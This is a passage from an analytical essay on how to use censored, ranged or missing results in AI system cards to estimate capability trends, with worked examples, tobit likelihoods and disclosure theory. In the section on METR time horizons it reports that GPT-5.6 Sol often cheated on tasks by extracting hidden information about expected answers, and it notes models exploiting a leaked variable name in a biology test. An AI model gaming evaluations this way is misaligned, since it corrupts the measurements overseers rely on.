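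The invented series would go wrong in the same way, except that its scores are rising. Suppose models G and H follow at t = 6 and t = 7, and both are reported as above the threshold. F, G and H all get the midpoint of 75%, and the estimated slope falls from 13.0 to 10.5, however far above 50% G and H scored. A forecaster could then announce a slowdown that came entirely from how the developer reports results.

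Substitution can also create a false trend, particularly when the reporting limit changes. In 2007 the Swedish programme switched laboratories for its metal measurements. The old laboratory had reported even very imprecise low values, while the new one gave only an upper limit for them. Sköld simulated a similar change in 20-year series with no real trend, introducing a reporting limit halfway through. A standard test should find a false trend in about 5% of such series. With substituted values, it found one in up to 100% of them, depending on how much the measurements varied. Dropping the values below the limit also worked poorly. A statistical model that treated each value below the limit as lying somewhere below it found a false trend in only 4% to 8% of the series. The next section explains how such models work.

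Developers also change their thresholds. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test with a threshold of 50%. The developer then raises the threshold to 70%, and the model's successor also scores 30%. If both cards report only that the model scored below the threshold, a forecaster who uses the midpoint between zero and the threshold will record 25% for the first model and 35% for the second, a ten-point gain.

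This kind of error also occurs in real data. In *Source apportionment of eleven trace metals across six São Paulo river basins*, 86.4% of the mercury records were below the detection limit, and the official database stored the limit itself as the measurement. The stored values showed a strong, statistically significant fall in mercury. The researchers treated the fall as an artefact of censoring, since a change in detection practice could have produced it.

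Sköld notes that if the reporting limit stays the same and there is no real trend, substituting midpoints doesn't create one, because it distorts every year equally. According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, the harm may also be negligible when few values fall below the cutoff and the cutoff is low relative to most measurements. System cards can easily fail both of these conditions. In the invented series, two of the five reported results are verdicts, and the threshold is in the middle of the scale. Even where substitution gives a good slope, the margin of error will be wrong, because the software treats a guess of 75% as a measurement.

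### Selection by date and selection by score

Model D's blank has barely changed the slope so far. With the true scores of the other five models, the slope is 12.6 instead of 12.5. Whether blanks distort a trend in general depends on how the developer chose what to publish.

Suppose the developer publishes every second score, whatever it is. A, C and E give a slope of 12.0, and the small error is a matter of chance. To see why, write the trend as

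score = a + b × t + ε

where ε is the scatter around the line and averages zero at every date. Choosing results by date alone leaves that average at zero. The least-squares slope is therefore still correct on average, although fewer points mean a wider margin of error.

This guarantee holds only if the trend has the right shape. The invented scores rise by 8 points at first and by as much as 15 later, so a straight line is only an approximation. If the developer published A, B and C and then stopped, the slope would be 9.5. Extending that line to F's date would give 59%, which is 14 points too low, even though nobody had hidden a result because of its score.

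Choosing results by their scores biases the slope even when the line has the right shape. Suppose the developer publishes a score only if it is below a threshold c, and suppose scores are normally distributed around the trend line with standard deviation σ. This scatter includes both luck with the questions and real differences between models, as when a small, cheap model is released between two large ones. Let m be the height of the trend line at some date, and let z = (c − m)/σ, the number of standard deviations from the line up to the threshold.

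While the line is far below the threshold, the developer publishes almost everything. As the line gets closer, the models that do better than the trend go over the threshold and disappear from the record, while those that do worse remain. The average published score therefore drops below the line:

average published score = m − σλ, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is also the probability that the developer publishes the score.

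The slope of the published scores depends on how this average changes as m rises. If m rises by one point, z falls by 1/σ. Since the derivative of λ with respect to z is −λ(z + λ), the term σλ grows by λ(z + λ) points. Subtracting this from the one-point rise in m gives the factor by which the local slope shrinks:

1 − λ(z + λ)

For a true slope of 12.5 points, a threshold of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the results are as follows.

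| Height of the trend line | z | Share of scores published | Average published score | Shrinkage factor | Apparent slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 98% | 29.4% | 0.89 | 11.1 |
| 40% | 1 | 84% | 37.1% | 0.63 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 42.0% | 0.36 | 4.5 |

Progress seems to level off just below the threshold, where a forecaster most needs to know its speed. A line fitted to the whole series would have a smaller error because it also includes earlier dates, when the developer published nearly everything.

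A developer that publishes only scores above the threshold also makes progress look slower. Early models then appear in the series only if they do unusually well, which raises its start. The same formula applies, with z measured from the threshold up to the line. Like hiding high scores, hiding low scores flattens the trend, but it makes the models look stronger instead of weaker.

The size of the bias depends on the scatter. If σ were 2 points instead of 10, only trend heights within about four points of the threshold would show much bias, and a series that rises 12.5 points per release would often skip that range. Outsiders tend to underestimate σ because selection also removes scatter. When the trend line is at the threshold, a true σ of 10 points shrinks to about 6 among the published scores. The normal distribution is also an approximation, and a poor one when scores are close to 0%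 or 100%.

### The best of several snapshots

A developer can also choose which of several results to publish as a single score. On each biology test, Anthropic reported the highest score among several snapshots of Opus 5, which is partly due to luck.

Suppose k snapshots are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed random error. Each snapshot's score is right on average, but the highest of the k scores is on average too high by about 0.56 standard deviations for k = 2, 1.03 for k = 4 and 1.42 for k = 8. On the 100-question test discussed earlier, where a model with a true score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points, the excess is about 2.8, 5.0 and 7.0 points.

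If a developer always reports the best of eight snapshots, every score is too high by a similar amount, which mostly cancels out when the slope is calculated. But if one card reports a single snapshot and the next reports the best of eight, the second score includes about seven points of luck. That is more than half of what a model in the invented series gains in half a year. A well-intentioned developer could cause this jump by testing more thoroughly as the stakes rise. Readers can't correct for it without knowing how many snapshots the developer tested, and Anthropic refers only to "multiple model snapshots" in the biology section of the Opus 5 card.

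Seven points is probably too much for real snapshots, which tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study developers who privately test several versions of a model and submit the best to a public ranking. If every pair of versions has a correlation of ρ, the gain from selecting on luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In one family of five fine-tuned models, they measured correlations of 0.40 on the mathematics test GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best of eight snapshots would then gain about 5.4 points at the GSM8K correlation or 1.7 at the MMLU correlation, instead of 7.0. The correction therefore depends on the test as well as on k.

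Outsiders know neither the number of hidden versions nor the correlation, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed minimum correlation, how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its lead stopped being statistically convincing. An analyst could do the same for a gain between two system cards, but would need both models' results for each question. There seems to be no published example.

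Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce this gap, and a developer allowed to keep only the higher rating would benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, a gap that may partly reflect a real difference in quality. In a simulation, testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 50 points. The researchers also found that Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the period before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models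 in the ranking, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of competitors.

Forecasters add a further round of selection when they plot only the record score at each date. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, using results for 173 models. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score exceeds its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller sample size, they conclude that the top score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the record's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller than that.

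Xu and colleagues tested their correction by choosing winners on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Among closely matched models, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a test with 125 tasks would inflate the winner's score about twice as much as one with 500. Some tests in system cards are much smaller, such as OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which has 22 challenges.

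## How can a threshold verdict or a range be used as data?

The statistical model that avoided false trends in Sköld's simulations can use a censored result without substituting a number for it. The analyst calculates how probable each published statement would be if a given trend line were true, then looks for the line that makes all the statements together most probable (the maximum-likelihood line).

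Let μ = a + b × t be the height of the line when a model comes out, and let σ again be the standard deviation of scores around it. An exact score y contributes the height of the bell curve at y, which is φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ. A result somewhere between l and u contributes the probability that a score would fall in that interval:

Φ((u − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ)

For "below 50%", u is 50 and l is, strictly speaking, 0, but the bell curve has so little area below zero here that we can drop the second term. The six invented models contribute these factors, and the likelihood is their product.

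| Model | What the system card gives | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | φ((12 − a)/σ)/σ |
| B | 20% | φ((20 − a − b)/σ)/σ |
| C | Below 50% | Φ((50 − a − 2b)/σ) |
| D | Nothing | 1 |
| E | 60% | φ((60 − a − 4b)/σ)/σ |
| F | Above 50% | 1 − Φ((50 − a − 5b)/σ) |

D's factor of 1 assumes that the blank has nothing to do with D's score, which may not be true of a real omission.

If σ is 10 points and the line starts at 10% and rises by 8 points per half-year, F's expected score is exactly 50%, so the probability of its verdict is 0.5. With a slope of 12 points per half-year, F's expected score is 70% and the probability of its verdict rises to 0.98, while the probability of C's verdict falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. F's verdict is therefore evidence against the flatter line.

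The likelihood is highest at a slope of 12.4 points per half-year, close to the true 12.5. The standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.4 using only the three exact scores and 2.4 using exact scores for all six models. So the verdicts add little precision, but they no longer distort the slope. If models G and H are added and both are above the threshold, the slope stays at 12.4, whereas with midpoints it fell to 10.5.

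Three exact scores are too few to estimate σ. Repeated runs of the same test or scores from similar evaluations would give a better value. Software that estimates σ from the three scores alone will return about 1.8 points, because A, B and E happen to lie almost on a line. With so little scatter, both verdicts look certain before they are included, so they have no effect on the fit. As with the three shortcuts, the result would be the same if F had scored 95%, because the estimate of how far F is above 50% depends only on the assumption of a straight line with normal scatter.

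The economist James Tobin introduced this kind of model in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods. Many households had spent nothing, so a straight line fit the data poorly. His method, now called the tobit model, suits a series that mixes exact scores with results beyond a known limit, and it extends easily to results reported as ranges.

In 1976 the statistician Bruce Turnbull showed how to estimate a whole distribution from intervals without assuming a bell curve. His method would be useful for estimating when developers first passed a threshold. Suppose three developers passed one at unknown times, the first between t = 2 and 4, the second between 3 and 5, and the third between 6 and 7. Turnbull's estimate puts two thirds of the crossings between 3 and 4, where the first two intervals overlap, and one third between 6 and 7. It does not determine how the crossings are spread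 within those intervals. Nobody seems to have published an application of either method to system cards, so both are proposals here.

### How much a verdict is worth

Statisticians measure how much a result says about the height of the trend line by its Fisher information. Adding up the information from independent results and taking one over the square root gives the standard error. An exact score has information 1/σ². If the line is z standard deviations from the threshold, an above-or-below verdict has, as a share of that,

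φ(z)² / [Φ(z) × (1 − Φ(z))]

| Distance from the line to the threshold | Information in a verdict, relative to a score |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 64% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

When a forecaster expects a model to score at the threshold, the verdict carries nearly two thirds as much information as the exact score. When the expected score is three standard deviations from the threshold, it would take almost 70 verdicts to replace one score, because each verdict is nearly certain in advance. These figures are averages over both possible verdicts, and a surprising verdict can be very informative. If the forecast line is at 30%, the standard deviation is 10 points and the card reports a score above 50%, either the model is a rare exception or the line is too low.

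Ranges stay informative over more of the scale than threshold verdicts do. If a developer always reported which quarter of the scale a score fell in, and σ was 10 points, each result would keep 63% to 69% of the information in the exact score as long as the trend line was between 25% and 75%. With the same σ, a verdict at a threshold of 50% would keep only 5% when the line was at 25%. Loosely worded ranges need wider limits, so an analyst might read "around half to three quarters" as 45% to 80%.

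A verdict can be much more useful for dating when a trend crossed the threshold than for estimating the trend's level. In the invented series, the scores of B and E show that the crossing happened between t = 1 and t = 4. C's verdict narrows this to between t = 2 and t = 4, removing a third of the range, though it gives only about a quarter as much information about the level as C's score would. F's verdict doesn't narrow the range, because E had already crossed. With the true scores, the crossing comes between D and E, at about t = 3.3.

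This reasoning assumes that later models never score worse, but sometimes they do. On Anthropic's forecasting task, lower error is better, and an error below 5.3 corresponds to about 40 hours of human effort. Opus 4.7 achieved 4.78 and Mythos 5 achieved 4.51, but Opus 5 then got 5.68. The verdicts alone would be "crossed", "crossed" and "not crossed". A reader could still date the first crossing to Opus 4.7 or earlier, as long as they didn't treat the later miss as evidence that no earlier model had crossed.

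A series made up entirely of verdicts on one threshold lets the analyst estimate when the line crosses the threshold, but not how many points per half-year it rises. The factors depend only on (c − a)/σ and b/σ, where c is the threshold, so doubling the slope, the scatter and the line's distance from the threshold leaves every probability unchanged. If the verdicts switch once from "below" to "above", even b/σ has no best value, because the fit keeps improving as the line gets steeper. Estimating the slope requires at least one exact score, a second threshold or outside knowledge of the scatter.

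### One verdict with its count

When a card reports both a verdict and the number behind it, readers can see how much the verdict alone would have hidden. One of Anthropic's biology tests, on the screening of DNA orders, has ten targets, and a model meets the "low concern" benchmark only if it succeeds on all ten with at least one method. Opus 5 did not meet the benchmark, which by itself means only that it succeeded on somewhere from 0 to 9 targets. Anthropic reports that it succeeded on 7, similar to Opus 4.8.

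If the model has the same chance p of success on each target, independently of the others, the verdict contributes 1 − p¹⁰ to the likelihood, while the count contributes 120 × p⁷ × (1 − p)³. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval for p is about 2% to 92% with the verdict and 39% to 89% with the count. The second interval is still wide because there are only ten targets, but it excludes the low values of p that the verdict allows.

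The benchmark is also demanding, because a model needs a success rate of 93% per target to have an even chance of getting all ten. At 90%, it would fail about two times out of three. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all got the same verdict, and a fourth model could be much better and still get it.

Reporting a result more precisely doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic notes that the protocol makes some of the grading vary between models, and it isn't confident that differences on this test would carry over to comparable real-world tasks. It also defines a separate "high concern" criterion for the test but doesn't say in its discussion of the results whether Opus 5 met it.

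### Verdicts that don't follow from one score

So far, we have assumed that each verdict depends on a single number. That is reasonable for an indicative threshold on one test, but often not for a capability threshold. For example, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below the threshold for novel biological weapons despite its good scores on two relevant evaluations. On the RNA design and prediction task, the model's average beat the first of two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of human participants. On the other evaluation, Opus 5 used only its own knowledge and beat a specialised protein model.

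Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the abilities they probe. If a high score is necessary but not sufficient for crossing the capability threshold, a "crossed" verdict implies a high score, but a "not crossed" verdict doesn't show whether the score was high or low. An analyst therefore shouldn't record "not crossed" as "below the benchmark". Opus 5 received that verdict despite scoring at or above the benchmark on both tests.

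It is safer to attach the verdict to the latent capability, θ, and give each test score its own factor. If c is the capability threshold on the scale of θ, the verdict's factor becomes

P("not crossed") = Φ((c − θ)/ω)

where ω stands for everything else that influences the judgement, such as staff experience with the model. The larger ω is, the less a verdict says about capability. Estimating θ and ω together requires pooling several evaluations, which brings its own problems.

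In automated AI research, ω seems to be large. Opus 5 beat the human-based thresholds on all but two of the tasks in Anthropic's automated suite, so the company still reports the results for comparison but no longer treats them as evidence that a model is below the capability threshold. Its conclusion relies mostly on staff who had used Opus 5 extensively and didn't find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

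This shift was already visible in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks, just above 0.6, the score below which Anthropic could confidently rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. It solved 21 of 45 difficult software problems, where the threshold was more than half. In a biology trial, experts who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as a control group, where the threshold was more than 2 times. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so it matters little which side of its threshold each score fell on, and the scores are far more informative than the verdicts.

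To support its judgement on AI research, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. To rule the threshold out, it required that fewer than half believe the model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, and that their median estimate of its productivity boost be below 3x. None of the 18 believed the model could do this, and the median estimate was 2x.

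Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but thought the survey's conditions were far too lenient. He argued that if a quarter of the staff had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. Anthropic's rule would have allowed up to 8 of the 18 to say so. He recommended setting a lower limit, publishing the exact questions and giving participants at least a week or two of access to the model before the survey. Anthropic's participants had spent more than two hours deliberately evaluating it.

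I find this criticism convincing, and it also shows why the count matters. A verdict of "ruled out" would cover anything from 0 to 8 believers among the 18 participants, while the actual count of 0 is the most reassuring result possible. If the participants were a random sample of similar staff, that count would put the share of believers below about 15%, with 95% confidence. But participants can all be wrong in the same direction, and two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

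### Uncertain thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic warned that the survey's thresholds were likely to change, and other thresholds are secret or vague. An analyst can include this uncertainty in the likelihood. Suppose the threshold is probably near m, with a standard deviation of τ. The difference between a model's score and the threshold then has a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and the factor for "below" becomes

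Φ((m − μ)/√(σ² + τ²))

An uncertain threshold acts like extra scatter. If σ and τ are both 10 points, a verdict right at the expected threshold carries 32% as much information as an exact score, compared with 64% if the threshold were known. This calculation applies to a single verdict. When several models are judged against the same unknown threshold, the analyst should estimate it once for all of them, because separate estimates would make the verdicts look more independent than they are.

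If the developer announces a new threshold, the analyst should compare each verdict with the threshold in force at the time. In the earlier example, two models both scored 30% while the threshold rose from 50% to 70%, and using midpoints made the second model appear ten points better. In the censored likelihood, a flat line at 30% makes both verdicts nearly certain, so they provide no evidence of a rise. If the developer rewrites the threshold without making clear whether it has become stricter, the analyst needs a separate m for each version and can learn little by comparing verdicts across the change.

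A policy's wording sometimes allows two different thresholds. Anthropic's policy covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is likely related to the automation of AI research. The company tests whether AI itself has doubled the pace of its progress, and in August 2026 it concluded that its models had not reached this point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's best guess as a doubling of the overall pace, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

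If 80% of the extra progress is due to AI, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. But if the whole speed-up counts as long as AI is the main reason for it, the threshold has been met. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the policy and the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An analyst could calculate the verdict's probability under each definition and average the two, weighted by how plausible each definition is.

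It is better still to use METR's estimate directly, because a probability describes the evidence much better than "crossed" or "not crossed". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is somewhat more than one in three.

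"Cannot rule out" needs a different lower limit from "above". Suppose a developer is willing to rule out a capability only when the score is at least d points below the threshold c. The factor is then

1 − Φ((c − d − μ)/σ)

With a threshold of 50%, a margin of 15 points and a σ of 10 points, a model expected to score 30% has a 31% chance of getting a "cannot rule out" verdict but only a 2% chance of scoring above 50%. Treating the verdict as a score above 50% would therefore make progress look much faster. If the developer has a separate category for models that have definitely crossed the threshold, a "cannot rule out" verdict also implies an upper limit on the score, and its likelihood factor becomes that of an ordinary interval.

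The margin d is rarely public and may grow as a developer becomes more cautious. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it concluded that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like. A more cautious company might have written "cannot rule out" based on the same evidence.

Precautionary verdicts similarly set a soft lower limit on capability and can't distinguish between models that share them. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Opus 5 the same precautionary verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, although Sol is the flagship and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

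### Results at the ceiling of a test

Tests also censor results without any decision by the developer. If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, its true success rate is above 97% with 95% confidence, but the test can't show how much harder the questions could have been before the model started failing. An analyst can record this result as "at least this capable".

METR's time horizons reached a ceiling of this kind in 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR runs the model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns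 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it makes sense to fit the trend to their logarithms. Sixteen hours is one hour doubled four times. If the trend predicts μ doublings for Mythos Preview, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the model contributes 1 − Φ((4 − μ)/σ) to the likelihood, which is the probability of a horizon above 16 hours. Substituting exactly 16 hours for every model at the ceiling would flatten the trend, as substitution did with lindane.

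GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

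270 hours is about 4.6 doublings of 11.3 hours. If horizons double every four months, the scoring rule alone changes the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. The two extreme rules resemble the two ways of counting refusals, since a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

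METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. To fit a trend, I would first use 11.3 hours, because METR scored earlier models by the same rule, and then refit with the result entered only as "at least 5 hours". METR believed that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, using it as a data point in a forecast would be circular.

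METR has since extended the scale, updating its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the top of the chart is now 1.3 doublings above the old ceiling.

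The new tasks also produced a floor effect. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. If every model scores zero, the test sets an upper limit on each model's ability but doesn't show which is closest to succeeding.

Long tasks are expensive to build, so some researchers have looked for more information in tests that models already pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, examines whether the way a model solves easy problems can predict its performance on hard ones. The researchers simulated saturation with older benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They treated questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly as saturated, and used the remaining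 questions to measure each newer model's actual capability.

The researchers then tried to predict that capability using only transcripts of easy questions that the models had solved correctly. The best method used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed greater ability. Across 16 newer models, its average squared error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that predicted the earlier models' average capability for every new model. Scoring transcripts one at a time or analysing features such as their length did not reliably beat the baseline.

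This baseline is easy to beat when models are improving, but in mathematics and science even the best method did not beat it in four of ten historical test periods. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method can therefore fail when a new kind of training changes how models work, which is when forecasters most need a warning.

Outsiders would also have trouble applying it to system cards because companies with closed models often don't release the models' reasoning. Hiding reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. But a developer could run the comparison on its own transcripts and publish the estimate with its error instead of another score near 100%.

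## What does a dropped or skipped evaluation say about the model?

Once models score near 100% on a test, developers usually stop running it, so a missing result can mean a high score. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, from the Opus 5 card because the best models could reach maximum or near-maximum scores. In its September card for Astra, OpenAI retired Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench for the same reason. It had used both tests to assess High capability in cybersecurity.

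Readers who take a missing score as a sign of weakness can rank models in the wrong order. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with leading American and Chinese ones using published scores. It found scores on MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500 only for Indian models. The best of these, Sarvam-105B, scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. The leading developers in the sample no longer reported either test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Opus 5 scored 91.6 and Sarvam-105B 81.7.

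Developers may call a test saturated or nearly saturated even when scores are well below 100%. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that TroubleshootingBench might be approaching saturation and that it was considering retiring the test, although Astra had scored only 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. An analyst who filled in 95% for any test dropped as saturated could therefore be wrong by more than 30 points. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published for a biology model eight weeks after the Astra card, still lists TroubleshootingBench.

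Retiring tests also changes the mix of those that remain. In its table of AI research tasks for Opus 5, Anthropic kept one unsaturated task and the tasks whose scores have no upper limit, and left out the rest. Suppose a card reports 95% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one, an average of 67.5%. If the next card drops the easy test and reports 55% on the hard one, the average falls 12.5 points even though the model improved on the hard test.

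### Studies that would not change the decision

Studies with human participants are expensive, and developers skip them when they expect the result to make no difference. Anthropic said it skipped them for Opus 5 because the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. If so, Opus 5 would have done no better in these studies than Mythos 5.

Anthropic's reason for skipping the studies is hard to check without them. It is based on how Opus 5 behaved on long projects, not on its automated biology scores. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated tests may not capture how much a model's general abilities help real biological research. An uplift trial could have measured some of that help, so it would have been a good test of the judgement that led Anthropic to consider it unnecessary.

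Anthropic's general rule allows it to omit such studies when they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That can happen when a model is far below a threshold, but also when a model is probably above it and the safeguards are already in place, in which case Anthropic may also discuss the threshold in less detail. The same missing trial can therefore support different conclusions about known and novel weapons. Opus 5 already has the protections meant for a model that could help people make known weapons, so the missing trial is compatible with a very high result for those weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic's reason for skipping the trial suggests a result no higher than Mythos 5's.

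A model rated as a precaution may also be less capable than its rating suggests. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology based on automated tests, red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, and said that further laboratory studies might change the rating. A study of Astra itself might therefore not have confirmed it.

### Tests that developers drop because they are flawed

A developer may drop a test because of a flaw that has nothing to do with how capable its newest model is. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, a test of AI research skills, after finding that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It also retired a test of DNA sequence design because the grader relied on another model's predictions, so a higher score might only show that the tested model had learned to copy that model's mistakes. Astra scored 11.27% on the DNA test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.7%,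 both far below the indicative threshold of 90%.

The strangest result came from the other biology test that OpenAI retired. In each task, the model had to predict which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Some interim versions worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true". Astra and its helpful-only version then both scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%.

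A leaked clue should make a test easier. If a model knew that one candidate was right and picked at random, it would be correct 20% of the time. Astra's score of zero may therefore reflect how it answered, for example by naming several proteins or none, more than what it knows about binding. OpenAI doesn't explain the score.

The leak contributed to the retirement, but OpenAI says it was already working on replacements before it began testing Astra. If so, Astra's score didn't prompt the decision. OpenAI also published the score, which was zero, so the retirement didn't hide a high result. The zero doesn't establish that Astra can't work with proteins. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most protein-design tasks. Those tasks are different, and the results include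 newer models than Astra, so they don't show what Astra should have scored in September.

### Time, secrecy and reputation

Testers sometimes run out of time. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did not complete its agentic tests of how easily Astra's behaviour could be monitored, and that the institute described its testing time as limited. A shortage of time alone gives no reason to expect a high or a low score. But a strong model may need longer tests, because it keeps making progress for hours while a weak one soon stops.

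Security is a more informative reason for leaving out a result. OpenAI had Astra work on a web browser and an operating system, and the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both. The company reported these successes but withheld the product names and technical details because users of unpatched software might be at risk. If a developer withheld a result entirely for this reason, readers could infer that the model had found something worth hiding.

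A result withheld for competitive reasons could be strong or weak. Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, and cites competitive reasons for withholding the rest. A company might want to hide a large speed-up from rivals or a disappointing one from investors. Anthropic also reported that the speed-up fell short of a sustained doubling, so readers who trust that summary can rule out the largest speed-ups.

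Outsiders most often suspect that developers drop or skip evaluations to protect their reputations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. It proposes tying model cards to usage policies and licences, which would make selective disclosure harder to sustain. For a dangerous capability, though, it isn't obvious whether a high or a low score is more favourable.

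### Does silence mean bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why readers might be able to infer the worst from a withheld result. Suppose every developer has run a test on which a high score looks bad, scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and readers can verify whatever developers publish. If readers guess that developers who don't publish scored 50% on average, every developer below 50% gains by publishing. The scores still hidden then average 75%, so developers between 50% and 75% want to publish too. This continues until only a developer with the maximum score has nothing to gain from publishing, and readers can treat a missing score as 100%.

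The argument weakens if publishing is costly. A developer may have to pay for a careful write-up, help competitors or reveal something about the test. Suppose the cost is equivalent to looking k points worse. A developer on the borderline, with score s, is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent:

s + k = (s + 100)/2

The right-hand side is the average score of developers that stay silent, and the solution is s = 100 − 2k. If k is 10 points, every developer that scores above 80% stays silent, and readers should expect a silent developer to have scored about 90%. If k is 30 points, every developer that scores above 40% stays silent, and the expected score falls to 70%.

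Any inference about the model from a missing score is even weaker because readers don't know which tests developers ran. When Agarwal and Jain found no published score, they could not tell whether the developer had skipped the test, run it without disclosing the result, left it out for strategic reasons or considered it irrelevant. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of public evidence on AI progress, acknowledges that private evaluations may be much denser than the public record.

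Suppose a developer has run the test with probability q, and readers know only that probability. Developers with bad results can now hide among those that never ran the test. In the same uniform example, with no cost of publishing, a developer that has run the test stays silent when its score is above

100 × (1 − √(1 − q))/q

Readers should also expect this score from a silent developer, counting what the untested models would have scored. If half of developers run the test, the expected score is 59%, only nine points above what readers would have guessed without the silence, and 29% of silent developers are hiding a result. If 90% run it, the expected score rises to 76%. Requiring developers to list the tests they ran would therefore make silence more informative even if they kept the scores private.

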